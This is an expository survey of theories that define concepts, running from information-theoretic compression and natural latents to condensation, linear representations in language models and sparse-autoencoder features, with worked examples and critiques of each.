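Shani and colleagues found that human categories such as furniture and birds compress less well than groupings taken from language models. Such categories may therefore not form a nearly optimal code, even if colour words do.

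They took the vectors that a model assigns to the words in their three classic data sets and sorted them with k-means, an algorithm that divides points into a chosen number of clusters around central points. They then scored the model's clusters and the human categories with

L = I(X; C) + β D,

where X is the item, C its category and D the average squared distance between an item's vector and the centre of its group. The first term is how many bits the category gives about which item it is. Sorting eight items into two groups of four gives 1 bit, leaving them all together gives 0, and separating them all gives 3. A low score therefore means a few tight groups.

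Shani and colleagues found that, with β set to 1, the models' clusters scored lower than the human categories at every number of clusters they tried. They take this to mean that language models compress aggressively, while people keep less efficient categories that allow more flexible reasoning.

The measure of spread makes that conclusion doubtful. D uses distances between the model's own vectors, and k-means looks for the clusters that minimize D. For the same number of groups, human categories could hardly score better than the k-means clusters except by being less equal in size, which lowers the first term. If a model's vectors put "crowbar" next to "crow", classifying a crowbar as a tool makes the human categories score worse, although the mistake is in the vectors. So the result shows that human categories are not the tightest clusters in a machine's space, but not how efficient they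 would be in a space of human meanings. The colour studies used a human space and found human categories close to optimal, so the two results do not conflict.

There is also little evidence that any inefficiency helps people reason flexibly. Shani and colleagues found no significant correlation across 13 models between L and scores on MMLU, a broad exam for language models (r = −0.20, p = 0.51). This suggests that compression is not the same as ability, but the study did not measure flexibility in people or machines.

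Some of the paper's other figures are uncertain too. Shani and colleagues compared the models' clusters with human categories using a measure that is 1 for identical groupings and 0 for chance agreement. They report an average of about 0.45 for the models' input vectors and about 0.55 for the best internal layer. But none of the input-vector scores in their detailed table is above 0.29, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 0.45.

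The comparison of typicality ratings gave a clearer and somewhat surprising result. Vectors from Word2Vec, a simple method from 2013, correlated with human ratings at 0.35 to 0.44 across the three data sets. The input vectors of Llama 3, a language model with 70 billion parameters, reached only 0.15 to 0.16. The study could not include closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude because their vectors were not accessible.

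Imel and Zaslavsky, in *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, had language models repeatedly learn and pass on colour-naming systems that were random at first. The systems became more efficient, as they do when people perform the task, but only Gemini 2.0 reproduced the wide range of trade-offs in human languages. The other models settled on simple vocabularies. This test measures how the models use words, so it avoids the problem of scoring human categories by a model's own distances. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) uses Shani and colleagues' data to test whether sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal state into separate features, recover human categories and typicality better than the original vectors do.

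### Concepts as parts of experience

The bottleneck needs a probability distribution and a choice of what matters. In *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence*, Hu (2025) tries to avoid both by defining a concept through its relation to everything an agent has experienced. The definition uses algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in a single string of bits. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, while most strings of that length have no description much shorter than themselves. K(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x given y as input.

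Hu's central condition is that each part of a collection must be recoverable from all the others:

K(xᵢ | all the other parts) ≈ 0 for every i.

Hu calls such a collection a determination and each part of it a concept. Experience itself is one of the parts. The simplest case uses three bits, in which the third is 1 if exactly one of the first two is 1. Any two of the bits determine the third. A larger example is a video of a cat, divided into the cat and the background, including where each piece belongs in each frame. The cat and the background are enough to recover the video, and the video and the background are enough to recover the cat. Hu aims to tie concepts to experience, so that an agent cannot simply invent them.

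The condition alone is much too weak. Take a random string as long as the video, and combine the two bit by bit with the same rule. Any two of the three strings give back the third, so the random string meets the definition of a concept. Hu therefore adds a measure of quality called excess information. For an experience I with parts P₁ and P₂, it is

Δ = K(P₁) + K(P₂) − K(I).

Suppose the shortest description of the video takes 1,000 kilobits. If the cat takes 300 and the background 720, the excess is 20, perhaps because both descriptions include the cat's outline. Cutting every frame down the middle might give halves of 560 and 590, an excess of 150, because both descriptions include information about the same fur and light. The random string would have an excess at least about as large as the whole recording.

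But low excess is not enough either, because the excess is also about zero when one part is the entire video and the other is empty. Hu acknowledges this, and relies on competition between concepts to rule it out. A new patch of experience X goes roughly to whichever part gives the shorter description of it, so P₁ gets it if K(X | P₁) is less than K(X | P₂). A concept that covered everything would therefore lose some of its content to another concept that could describe that content more briefly. Concepts can grow, shrink, split and merge in this way, as "planet" shrank when astronomers excluded Pluto. With a very simple code, the competition reduces to k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest centre, so prototypes with straight borders between them are a special case.

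No algorithm can find K(x) for every x, because it would also solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether an arbitrary program ever stops, and no algorithm can do that. Searching through programs and keeping the shortest found so far that prints x gives an upper limit on K(x), but in general there is no way to confirm that no shorter program exists. Finding a short program can therefore prove that one part is recoverable from the others, but failing to find one does not prove that the part is unrecoverable. Excess information is even harder to estimate, because it subtracts K(I), and an upper limit on K(I) does not give an upper limit on the difference. Hu compares splits of the same experience by the best descriptions found so far, and accepts that a better description may later reverse the ranking.

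The "≈" in the condition causes another difficulty because it allows an error that grows with the logarithm of the complexities involved. Hu notes that such a tolerance is meaningful only for an infinite family of increasingly long strings. One person's experience is a single finite string, so the condition has no exact cut-off for it.

Complexity also depends on the programming language. Changing the language changes every K(x) by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a program that translates between the two languages. That amount hardly matters when x is a lifetime of video, but the program for "powers of two" is very short, and the amount could easily exceed the difference in length between that program and the one for "quix". The problem of primitives therefore remains for the small concepts that people use most.

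Hu offers an account of how people share concepts. If someone points to the cat in the first frame of a video, a viewer who uses the same procedure can follow it through the rest. Hu proves that small hints can single out only divisions with low excess information, which may help to explain why people can learn to recognise guacamole from a few examples. However, two people's experiences are different strings, so their concepts of a cat are also different strings. In Hu's account, a hint could still lead each of them to a suitable part of their own experience, but only if they already share a procedure. Condensation and natural latents, two other approaches, are attempts to find conditions under which different minds must arrive at matching concepts without a shared procedure.

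## Concepts as hidden variables that different minds must share

When one gear drives another, an engineer can predict what the second gear will do from a few quantities, such as how fast the first one turns, even though nobody could track the motion of their atoms. A machine or an alien would probably need the same quantities to make the same prediction. John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis generalises from such cases. He takes an abstraction to be a summary of whatever information about one part of the world is relevant far away. His hypothesis is that most human concepts are such summaries, and that a wide range of minds arrive at approximately the same ones.

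### Several claims in one

The hypothesis holds that a summary much smaller than a full description can capture how distant things affect each other. It also holds that different minds draw their abstractions from one limited stock of such summaries, and that a capable mind can learn one it lacks. For example, someone who has never seen snow needs only a few examples to learn what it is.

The stock of concepts must also consist of distinct items. An observer can estimate a gear's temperature and speed from any small patch of metal, but can estimate the product of the two just as easily. If minds could use any such combination as a concept, two minds could keep the same information and still have no concept in common.

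The most important claim for a definition of human concepts is that people's concepts belong to this stock. The rest of the hypothesis could be true even if people sorted the world in ways that suited their own bodies and customs. *Natural Latents* cites word learning as evidence of shared concepts. Babies learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down the possible meanings before they heard it. But babies also share a human brain, so this evidence can't show whether the narrowing comes from the world or from human biology. The paper also cites similarities between the internal representations of different AI models, which bear on that question more directly.

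Wentworth's telephone theorem, an early result, addresses the claim about the world. Suppose a message passes along a chain in which each link depends only on the one before. The amount of information about the first link can fall along the chain but never rise, and it cannot fall below zero, so it must level off. Far down the chain, each link passes on a summary of the first almost unchanged. However, the theorem sets no limit on the size of this summary. In a chain that copies perfectly, the summary is the whole message. The theorem therefore does not prove that useful summaries are usually small, which is an observation about our world.

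### Mediation and redundancy

Wentworth and Lorell's paper starts from a problem that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous. Two models can make the same predictions with completely different internal structures. In the paper's setup, Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of two observables, X₁ and X₂, and each model explains them with its own latent variables. Wentworth and Lorell ask what Alice's latent must be like for her to know that it is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob has chosen.

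The answer uses two conditions. A latent Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂ if they are independent once its value is known:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).

The bias of a die mediates between its rolls. Before anyone knows the bias, a run of sixes makes another six more likely, but once the bias is known, earlier rolls don't help predict the next one.

A latent is redundant if each observable is enough to determine it by itself. There must be functions f₁ and f₂ such that

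Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

In the paper's example, one can tell the colour of a photographed bicycle from any of several small patches of the picture. When one observable Xᵢ determines Λ only approximately, the error is the entropy that remains in Λ once Xᵢ is known, H(Λ | Xᵢ). The error in mediation is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, also in bits.

A natural latent meets both conditions. The standard example is the temperature of a gas that has settled into equilibrium. Any sizeable portion of the gas is enough to estimate the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the exact motion of the molecules in one portion is almost no help in predicting their motion in another.

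A latent can trivially satisfy mediation by recording everything, or redundancy by recording nothing, but a natural latent must satisfy both. It therefore contains all the information in any other redundant variable, and any other mediator contains all the information in the natural latent.

### Why only natural latents guarantee translation

The paper's first theorem is that a mediator determines anything redundant. Suppose Bob's latent mediates between X₁ and X₂, and Alice's latent is redundant, meaning it can be computed from either X₁ or X₂ alone. Once the value of Bob's latent is fixed, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so the value of Alice's latent computed from X₁ is independent of the value computed from X₂. But these two values always match, and two independent quantities can always match only if neither varies. Fixing Bob's latent therefore fixes Alice's, so hers is a function of his.

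If Alice's and Bob's latents are both natural, the argument also works in reverse, so each determines the other. With approximate conditions, the entropy of the redundant latent given the mediator is at most

ε_med + 2ε_red,

where ε_med is the error in mediation and ε_red is the error in redundancy.

The second theorem shows that Alice has no other way to get her guarantee. Bob may use any mediator, and X₁ is itself a mediator because, once it is known, it no longer varies and so cannot depend on X₂. For Alice's latent to be a function of every latent Bob might use, it must be a function of X₁ alone and, by the same reasoning, of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

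The second theorem assumes that Alice's latent mediates. Without this assumption, she could choose a constant, such as the number 7, which is trivially a function of anything Bob might use but explains nothing.

### Two batches of coin flips

*Natural Latents* illustrates the first theorem with a coin whose bias is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches are the observables. The coin's bias mediates between them exactly, because the flips are independent once the bias is known.

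The majority result is almost redundant. The first batch determines its own majority exactly, and the second batch nearly always has the same one, so knowing the second batch leaves an average of only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the majorities are in real doubt only if the bias is within 0.03 of one half. The chance of that is about 0.06, and the uncertainty is then roughly one bit, which gives an average of about 0.06 bits.

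With ε_med = 0 and ε_red = 0.058, the theorem implies that the bias determines the first batch's majority to within about 0.12 bits. Counting the two redundancy errors separately halves this bound, because one of them is zero. The true value is about 0.04 bits, so the bound is loose but still informative.

The majority is not a natural latent. The two batches share nearly 4 bits of information, and the majority can carry at most one because it is either heads or tails. If Carol knows only that most flips in the first batch were heads, learning that the count was 900 to 100 would still change what she expects of the second. The bias is much closer to a natural latent, because either batch gives nearly the same estimate of it.

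### Two bits that usually agree

Many pairs of observables have no natural latent. Suppose X₁ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and X₂ matches it 90% of the time. If f₁(X₁) always equals f₂(X₂), then f₁(0) and f₁(1) must each equal both f₂(0) and f₂(1), because all four combinations of values can occur. The only redundant latent is therefore a constant, which does not explain why the bits usually agree. More generally, according to the paper, an exact natural latent exists only if some constraint links the observables without exception and accounts for all the dependence between them.

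Allowing approximation does not help much here. A constant latent leaves 0.53 bits of dependence between X₁ and X₂ unexplained. If Alice uses X₁ as her latent and Bob uses X₂, each has a perfect mediator, but knowing one latent still leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the other, nearly half the total.

More observations can solve the problem. Suppose that one hidden bit produces eighteen visible ones, each of which matches it 90% of the time, and that the visible bits are split into two groups of nine, with each group treated as a single observable. The majority in a group is wrong less than once in a thousand cases, so either group leaves at most about 0.01 bits of uncertainty about the hidden bit, which is now very nearly a natural latent. "Dog" might work in the same way. A tail or a bark is weak evidence on its own, but two large collections of such cues could each be enough to tell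 whether an animal is a dog.

### What the two minds must already have in common

The theorems rest on three premises, and each leaves out cases that matter.

The theorems assume that Alice and Bob give the same probability to every combination of values of X₁ and X₂, although they may disagree about anything else. This assumption is more realistic for two people with similar experience than for a person and a machine that predicts much more accurately. If Alice thinks two gauges always agree, while Bob thinks they agree 90% of the time, the common reading is a natural latent in her model but has no exact counterpart in his. The theorems allow small errors in mediation and redundancy but not, in general, in the assumption that the probabilities match. Wentworth acknowledges this limitation and says that a version of the theory based on program lengths partly avoids it.

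Alice and Bob must also divide the world into the same observables. Suppose two specks of dust drift in the same air current, and their positions, X₁ and X₂, follow bell curves of equal width. The positions are correlated because the current moves both specks. But one can also describe the specks by the midpoint between them and the gap from one to the other. These are independent, so the only natural latent is a constant, which carries no information about the current.

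Wentworth replies to this kind of objection that physics provides a preferred way to divide the world into variables, because things act directly only on their neighbours. Someone who used variables that mixed five distant places would ignore the world's causal structure. This rules out many strange descriptions but perhaps not all, since physicists often describe a group of particles by its centre of mass and the distances from it.

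The remaining premise is that each agent's latents explain all the dependence between the observables. No single everyday concept does this. For example, someone who knows that an animal is a dog can still infer from its small outline that its bark will be high. A defender can reply that Bob's latent may include everything in his model that connects the outline to the bark, rather than a single concept. With that reading the theorem still applies, but its conclusion is weaker. Alice knows that she could work out her concept from Bob's whole collection of latents, but not that any one of his concepts matches it.

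Even when all three premises hold, the theorem guarantees only that a mind has certain information, not that it stores the information in a particular way. A machine that kept the temperature of a gas only in encrypted form would satisfy the theorem, because the encrypted number still determines the temperature, but working out how to decrypt it could be extremely hard. Wentworth accepted this criticism of his earlier results, which also did not address how minds encode their abstractions.

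### Which latent is "dog"?

The theorems show which latents would be safe to translate, given a probability distribution over observables, but they don't refer to people. The choice of observables largely determines the result. For example, if X₁ and X₂ are tissue samples from one animal, each contains nearly the whole genome, so the natural latent includes the genome, which identifies an individual rather than a kind.

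Either sample would reveal that the animal is a dog, so this fact is redundant, and by the first theorem Bob's latents determine it. But they also determine the animal's eye color, its sex, and every other fact that either sample would reveal, and the theorem does not distinguish "dog" from the rest. To get closer to "dog", one could let each observable be a large group of animals of the same unknown kind. The natural latent would then describe what animals of that kind are like. But somebody would first have to sort the animals into kinds, which is part of what the definition was supposed to explain.

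Defining a concept as a natural latent makes clear what kind of object it is, a random variable, and when two concepts are the same, which is when each determines the other. Temperature in Celsius is then the same concept as temperature in Fahrenheit, which is a welcome result. But "dog" is also the same concept as "not a dog", because anyone who knows whether one applies knows whether the other does, and "equilateral triangle" is the same as "equiangular triangle", which Peacocke's criterion keeps separate.

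Some of the evidence about human concepts fits the theory. In Rips's experiment, people still tended to call a creature a bird after chemicals had made it insectlike. The creature would still carry traces of its origin throughout its body, so we would expect this if people track something that many parts of an animal record. Ad hoc categories, such as things to save from a burning house, fit the theory much less well. Numbers are also a problem for it. "Three" is as good a candidate as any for a concept that all minds would have, but if a rug, a jumper and a bottle lie on a floor, none of them carries any information about how many objects there are.

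Borderline cases raise a different problem. People who wavered over whether bookends are furniture had enough information about bookends, so a latent that they could infer from the object would not explain why they wavered.

Fairness is even harder to define this way. If it were a natural latent over the facts of a case, the two people who disagree about how to divide $80 could both infer it from those facts, and at least one would be mistaken. What people call fair is easier to treat as a latent, because their words and actions are observable, but identifying that latent would not settle the dispute over the $80.

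### Filing information by question

A natural latent is a single variable that all the observables have in common. But human concepts seem to come in layers, with "animal" covering everything that "dog" covers and much more. Sam Eisenstat's 2025 theory of condensation allows for such layers. *Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains the theory using the example of an information desk whose clerks look up answers in a set of notebooks.

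Each notebook has tags for the questions it helps answer. A visitor may ask several questions at once, and the clerk must fetch every notebook with any of the relevant tags. The only thing to minimize is the amount of text fetched. If notes on differential equations help with questions about both fluids and animal populations, they should go in a notebook of their own with both tags. Copying them into separate notebooks on fluids and animal populations would make the clerk fetch them twice whenever a visitor asked about both.

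In the probabilistic version of the theory, questions become "given" variables, notebooks become latent variables, and amounts of text become entropies. No filing system can answer a set of questions with fewer bits than their joint entropy. The condensation is perfect when every possible set of questions needs only this minimum number of bits.

*Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives a small example. A fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools. Then each of three words is drawn at random, from "cat" and "dog" if the topic is animals or from "hammer" and "saw" if it is tools. This makes four bits of information, one for the topic and one for each word. The table shows how many bits a clerk must read under three ways of filing them.

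| Filing system | Word 1 | Words 1 and 2 | Words 2 and 3 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each whole word filed separately | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Topic filed under all three words | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Topic filed under words 2 and 3 only | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Minimum possible | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

In the first system, the topic is hidden inside every word, so the clerk reads it again with each word. The third system has a separate entry for the topic, but the entry for word 1 must repeat it, and the clerk must read an extra bit to answer any question that combines word 1 with another word. Only the second system reaches the minimum every time. On this theory, a concept has two parts, a piece of information and the set of things it is about, and the right information paired with the wrong set gets a worse score.

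### When two filing systems must agree

Eisenstat proved that two perfect condensations of the same given variables must correspond. Each notebook, taken together with all those of wider scope, matches its counterpart taken the same way, though single notebooks alone may not match. In the word example, suppose Alice writes 0 for "cat" or "hammer" and 1 for "dog" or "saw", while Bob writes 0 for "cat" or "saw" and 1 for "dog" or "hammer". Seeing Alice's 0 alone doesn't help predict whether Bob wrote 0 or 1, but if they know the topic, each can translate the other's record exactly.

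Gillen and Chiang (2026), in *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents*, explain when perfect condensation is possible. Each latent must be recoverable from any one of the given variables it contributes to, as the topic is from any one of the three words. The latents must also be independent of each other, except where a wider one influences a narrower one. The first condition is the same as redundancy, and the second serves the same purpose as mediation. Two bits that agree 90% of the time therefore have no perfect condensation either.

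Gillen and Chiang also show how to convert between the theories. Filing a natural latent under all the observables, and each observable under itself, produces a condensation with at most twice the error. In the other direction, one can collect every latent in a condensation that contributes to more than one observable in a chosen group. The result mediates between those observables, but in general one can recover it only from all of them except one, not from each alone. It becomes an ordinary natural latent if no smaller subgroup has information of its own in common. The agreement between natural latents is then a special case of the agreement between condensations.

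To show what the extra structure adds, Gillen and Chiang use 36 points on a plane that form four clusters, which form two groups. One model predicts each point from all the earlier ones. It may predict perfectly, but answering a question about a few late points requires nearly all of the model. A second model has separate variables for the centre of each group, the centre of each cluster and the shape the clusters share. Answering most questions requires much less of this model, but its predictions are imperfect because one point gives only a rough idea of where its cluster's centre lies.

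The condition for perfect condensation is too strict for most real concepts, since a single glimpse of a dog, for example, rarely reveals everything about it. *Research directions in condensation* (2026) proposes a weaker condition, under which a latent need only be recoverable from any large enough set of the observations it affects. In its example, each observation is the total of two rolls from different dice in a collection of biased dice. A die's bias can't be recovered from any single total, but it can be from many. If the latents also differ enough in scope, those of two such condensations should match one to one.

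When scopes are close together, a weaker kind of agreement is still possible. Suppose that two people summarise a long random walk, in which each step goes up or down by chance. Each remembers the height at the middle of the walk, then at the middle of each half, and so on, but they divide the walk at slightly different places. The heights they remember may all differ, but a few of one person's heights together largely determine each of the other's. If human concepts are like this, expressing one person's concept would often take several of another person's. According to the post, which gives the random walk as a problem for further work, there is still no good general account of such cases.

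### What condensation leaves open

Demski doubts that condensation is a good model of thinking. It counts what a mind retrieves but ignores the work of finding and using it. It also depends on visitors asking several questions at once. If they asked only one at a time and storage didn't count, the best system by this measure would be a separate notebook for each answer, and sharing abstractions between notebooks would bring no benefit. *Condensation and relevance* (2026) describes a further weakness in the version of the theory that uses actual strings of text. Recording one coin flip takes a whole bit however biased the coin is, so a clerk who files each flip separately gains nothing by also recording the bias.

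The theory can accommodate purposes, because the given variables can be any questions an agent cares about. If one of them is "What should we save from the fire?", an ad hoc category could be worth having. But agents are guaranteed to agree only if they start from the same given variables. Demski reports that Eisenstat regards Wentworth's approach as too objective and prefers to explain what minds have in common without assuming one correct way to represent the world. The current mathematics of condensation still picks out a correct set of latents, up to translation, once the questions are fixed.

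Evidence from real systems is thin. Kirchner applied the condensation score to features taken from small language models, including GPT-2. On artificial data with seven hidden yes-or-no features, a sparse autoencoder got 86% of the way from the trivial filing system to the ideal one. In another test, where the hidden concept was which of 50 words had appeared earlier, an older statistical method, principal component analysis, did better than the autoencoder. This was because each method could use only four yes-or-no features, and four broad divisions of the 50 words convey more than four features that each pick out one word. So the score measures something about how well features fit the data. But Kirchner did not test the theory's central claim, that two high-scoring representations contain the same concepts.

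Work on natural abstractions has a similar gap. Wentworth reported in 2022 that attempts to compute them in the Game of Life, a simple simulated world, had mostly failed, while a more limited method had worked well on a network that generates images. Neither experiment had been written up.

### Which human concepts would carry over

Even in the same environment, an agent's senses and goals affect which summaries are worth keeping. A bee and a gardener, for instance, need different facts about a flower. A defender of the hypothesis can answer that these differences shrink as minds become more capable. For example, people cannot see infrared light, but they acquired the concept once they had instruments and a use for it. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, because a defender can always explain a missing concept by saying the mind is not yet capable enough.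 The claim that "most" minds converge is also hard to test until somebody specifies which minds count.

Wentworth traces much of his disagreement with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky to this hypothesis. He writes in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* that if he came to think it false, many of his other views about AI would move towards Yudkowsky's. In the extreme case, where a machine shares no human concepts, even a perfect set of examples of good behaviour would not help.

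Yudkowsky replied that he did not expect so complete a mismatch. He would not be surprised to find something recognisable as a thought about electrons inside an AI system. He expected less overlap in concepts about what one can do with things, and the least in concepts whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. "Easy to understand" is an example, since how easy a proof is depends on the reader as well as the proof. He put human values in this last group, along with corrigibility, a machine's willingness to let people correct it.

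The theorems fit this division quite well. An electron's charge shows up in many separate measurements, and any mind that predicts them all needs some equivalent of it. What people say and do also gives evidence of what they find easy or fair, so a machine that predicted people well would have reason to represent that too. But the machine would represent it as a fact about people, much as an anthropologist can describe a taboo without obeying it. Neither natural latents nor condensation gives any reason to expect the machine to use that concept in choosing its own actions.

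## Concepts as directions and features in neural networks

The theorems about natural latents and condensation concern what information a mind must hold, but not how it stores that information. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of trained neural networks, start from how networks store information. At each layer, a language model turns each piece of text into a list of numbers, often thousands long, called an activation. Researchers look for parts of these activations that correspond to concepts people would recognise.

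### What researchers mean by "concept"

To find a concept's direction in a network, researchers usually start with a set of labelled examples. For sentiment, a researcher might label film reviews as positive or negative, record the network's activations for them, and look for a direction that separates the two groups. One method subtracts the average activation of the negative reviews from that of the positive ones. Another fits a linear probe, which is a list of weights w and a number b such that w · h + b is above zero when h is the activation of a positive review and below zero otherwise. The researcher may then call the direction found by either method the network's concept of sentiment.

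Two studies can use the same name for different sets of examples. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) points out that one study of gender used word pairs such as "king" and "queen", while another used sentences that bring out gender bias, including one about a nurse.

The labels may also divide things differently from the way the network does. Lee and colleagues describe a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes that classified pieces as black or white were only 62 to 75% accurate, while probes that classified them as "mine" or "yours" reached 99%. Someone who had tested only for colour might have concluded that no simple direction represents the board.

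### A concept as something that can change alone

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that networks represent concepts as directions. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) formalized it in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, defining a concept as any factor that can change while the others stay fixed. For example, a text can change from English to French and keep its meaning. They model a concept as a variable with two values. The context influences this variable, which in turn influences the next word. They specify each concept with pairs of words that differ only in that variable, such as "man" and "woman" or "king" and "queen".

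Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values is possible. Gender and the choice between English and French are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. A change from English to French and a change from English to Russian are not separable, because one word cannot undergo both.

A language model assigns a vector λ to the context and a vector γ(y) to each possible next word y, and makes the probability of y proportional to exp(λ · γ(y)). The logarithm of the odds of "queen" against "king" is therefore

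λ · [γ(queen) − γ(king)].

If this difference points the same way for every pair, a single direction measures the concept in any context. Park and colleagues also show that contexts have a matching direction. Adding it to λ raises the odds of "queen" against "king" but does not affect the odds of "king" against "roi". Their definition connects three things that researchers had meant by "linear": a direction shared by many pairs, a probe that measures the concept, and a vector that steers the output.

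The model's predictions do not determine the angles between concepts. If every word vector γ(y) is multiplied by an invertible matrix A, and every context vector λ by the inverse of A's transpose, the products λ · γ(y) stay the same, and so do the predictions. Suppose gender is the direction (1, 0) and language is (0, 1), at right angles. A matrix that sends (a, b) to (a + b, b) leaves gender where it is but moves language to (1, 1), 45 degrees from gender.

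Park and colleagues therefore propose measuring angles in a way that puts separable concepts at right angles, and they estimate this measure from the model's vocabulary. In LLaMA-2, a language model from Meta, they found shared directions for a range of concepts, with separable ones close to right angles. The shared directions are better evidence than the angles, because two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions are already nearly at right angles, with a cosine of typically about 0.016. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of this work, reports that the predicted angles appear practically everywhere, including where they should not.

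This version is a narrow definition of human concepts because it cannot specify a concept like "animal", which has no natural opposite and so no pairs like "king" and "queen". In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park et al. extend the theory to such concepts and test it on more than 900 of them, though the same critique applies to the shapes they report. The original version also assumes that each word determines the concept's value, so it cannot represent borderline cases such as bookends.

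### Why training might produce directions

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation of why such directions arise. In its model, a set of hidden yes-or-no concepts generates text, and each word reveals the values of all of them, while the text before it may reveal only some. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" shows that the next word concerns royalty but leaves its gender open.

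Suppose that, in every context that leaves gender open, the odds of "king" against "queen" equal the odds of "man" against "woman". Then γ(king) − γ(queen) and γ(man) − γ(woman) must have the same inner product with each such context vector, so the two differences agree in every direction those context vectors span.

Other contexts do determine the gender. After a context that rules out men, "king" and "man" should have almost no chance of coming next, and training keeps pushing their probabilities towards zero. Jiang and colleagues prove that gradient descent, the standard method of training by small corrections, then turns the differences for all such pairs towards the direction that separates the two kinds of context by the widest margin.

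This second proof makes linear directions in a real model unsurprising but doesn't guarantee them, because it covers only a simplified part of training. It also takes the hidden concepts as given, so it can explain how a network would store gender if gender helped to generate the text, but it doesn't show which concepts generate real text.

### Circles, spirals and missing directions

Later research has found directions for many concepts, but not all. Lee and colleagues list sentiment, truthfulness, political leaning and the latitude of places as concepts with directions. But the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week on a circle, which needs two dimensions. On a circle, going forward two days is the same rotation from any starting day, whereas a line would have to put Sunday and Monday at opposite ends. Other models arrange numbers on a spiral. A linear formula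 captures the relation between countries and their capitals but not the one between companies and their chief executives, apparently because companies and their chief executives appear together less often in the training text.

Networks therefore do not represent every feature as a single direction. They do represent some features this way, as the cases above show, but Lee and colleagues object that no counterexample could refute this weaker claim. They propose that each claim specify the model, the layer, the feature and the data. It should also state whether the network uses the feature or a probe can merely detect it, because later layers may ignore information that a probe can find. The proofs by Park and Jiang apply only to a model's last layer, but researchers usually find the clearest directions in the middle layers and do not yet know why.

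The hypothesis also needs a rule for when two directions are the same. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that a probe and a difference between activations behave differently when the coordinates change. In the example with gender and language, suppose (0, 1) is both the difference between French and English activations and the probe that detects French. After the change of coordinates, the difference becomes (1, 1), but the probe that gives the same readings is still (0, 1). The two matched only because of the original coordinates. Yao and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is a family of claims, which differ over which changes leave a representation the same.

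### How a sparse autoencoder works

A probe can find only concepts that somebody has labeled, while a sparse autoencoder can search for features without using labels. Sparse autoencoders rely on the idea that a network can store more features than it has dimensions, by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles and using only a few at a time. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, even if a linear readout must be able to recover them.

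Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, set out the standard method, which works as follows:

1. Run text through a language model and record an activation x, a list of n numbers.
2. Compute f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc), a list of m numbers, where m is usually much larger than n. The function σ sets most of them to zero and leaves none negative.
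3. Rebuild the activation as x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and the matching number in f is how active that feature is.
4. Adjust the matrices W and the constants b, over a large body of text, to make ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f) small. The first term is the error in the rebuilt activation. The second is a penalty for using many features, and here λ sets its weight.
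5. Read the passages that activate each feature and give it a name.

One feature in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet was active on text about the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers increased the feature's activity, the model wrote more about the bridge.

### Why the features are not unique

Leask and colleagues asked whether this method finds "canonical" features, meaning a unique and complete list of features that do not divide into smaller ones. The sparsity penalty is a reason to doubt that it does. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. Six features are enough to describe every coloured shape, but each coloured shape then needs two active features, such as "blue" and "square". With nine features, one for each combination, only one is active at a time. Suppose also that each direction has length 1, "blue" and "square" are at right angles, and the penalty is the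 sum of the activities. The penalty for a blue square is then 1 + 1 = 2 with six features and √2, or about 1.41, with nine. The penalty is lower with a "blue square" feature, although that feature adds no information.

To test completeness, Leask and colleagues trained autoencoders with between 768 and 98,304 features on GPT-2, and moved features from larger autoencoders into smaller ones. Some of the added features reduced the error, so the smaller autoencoders had missed information. Others largely duplicated existing features. The researchers then trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first, and it broke many of them into parts. A feature for "Einstein", for example, split into features that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

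A feature with parts can still be treated as a concept, since people have a concept of Einstein too. The difficulty is that the chosen size determines whether "blue square" or "blue" appears on the list. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the size to suit the task.

Even autoencoders of the same size can learn different lists of features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values. They then paired up the features to maximize total similarity. A feature counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions were both matched to the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For Pythia 160M, a small language model, 42% of about 32,000 features were shared. For the larger Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features, 30% were shared. Across nine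 runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical run appeared in no other run.

At least one unshared feature had a clear meaning, an abbreviated country name in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, although the feature matched with it in the other run was almost unrelated. The amount of overlap also depends on the method. An older type of autoencoder gave more stable features, and earlier studies of small autoencoders on GPT-2 had found that more than 90% of features were shared. Because the language model stayed the same in these experiments, the results show that autoencoders do not find a unique list of features. The model may still have stable concepts.

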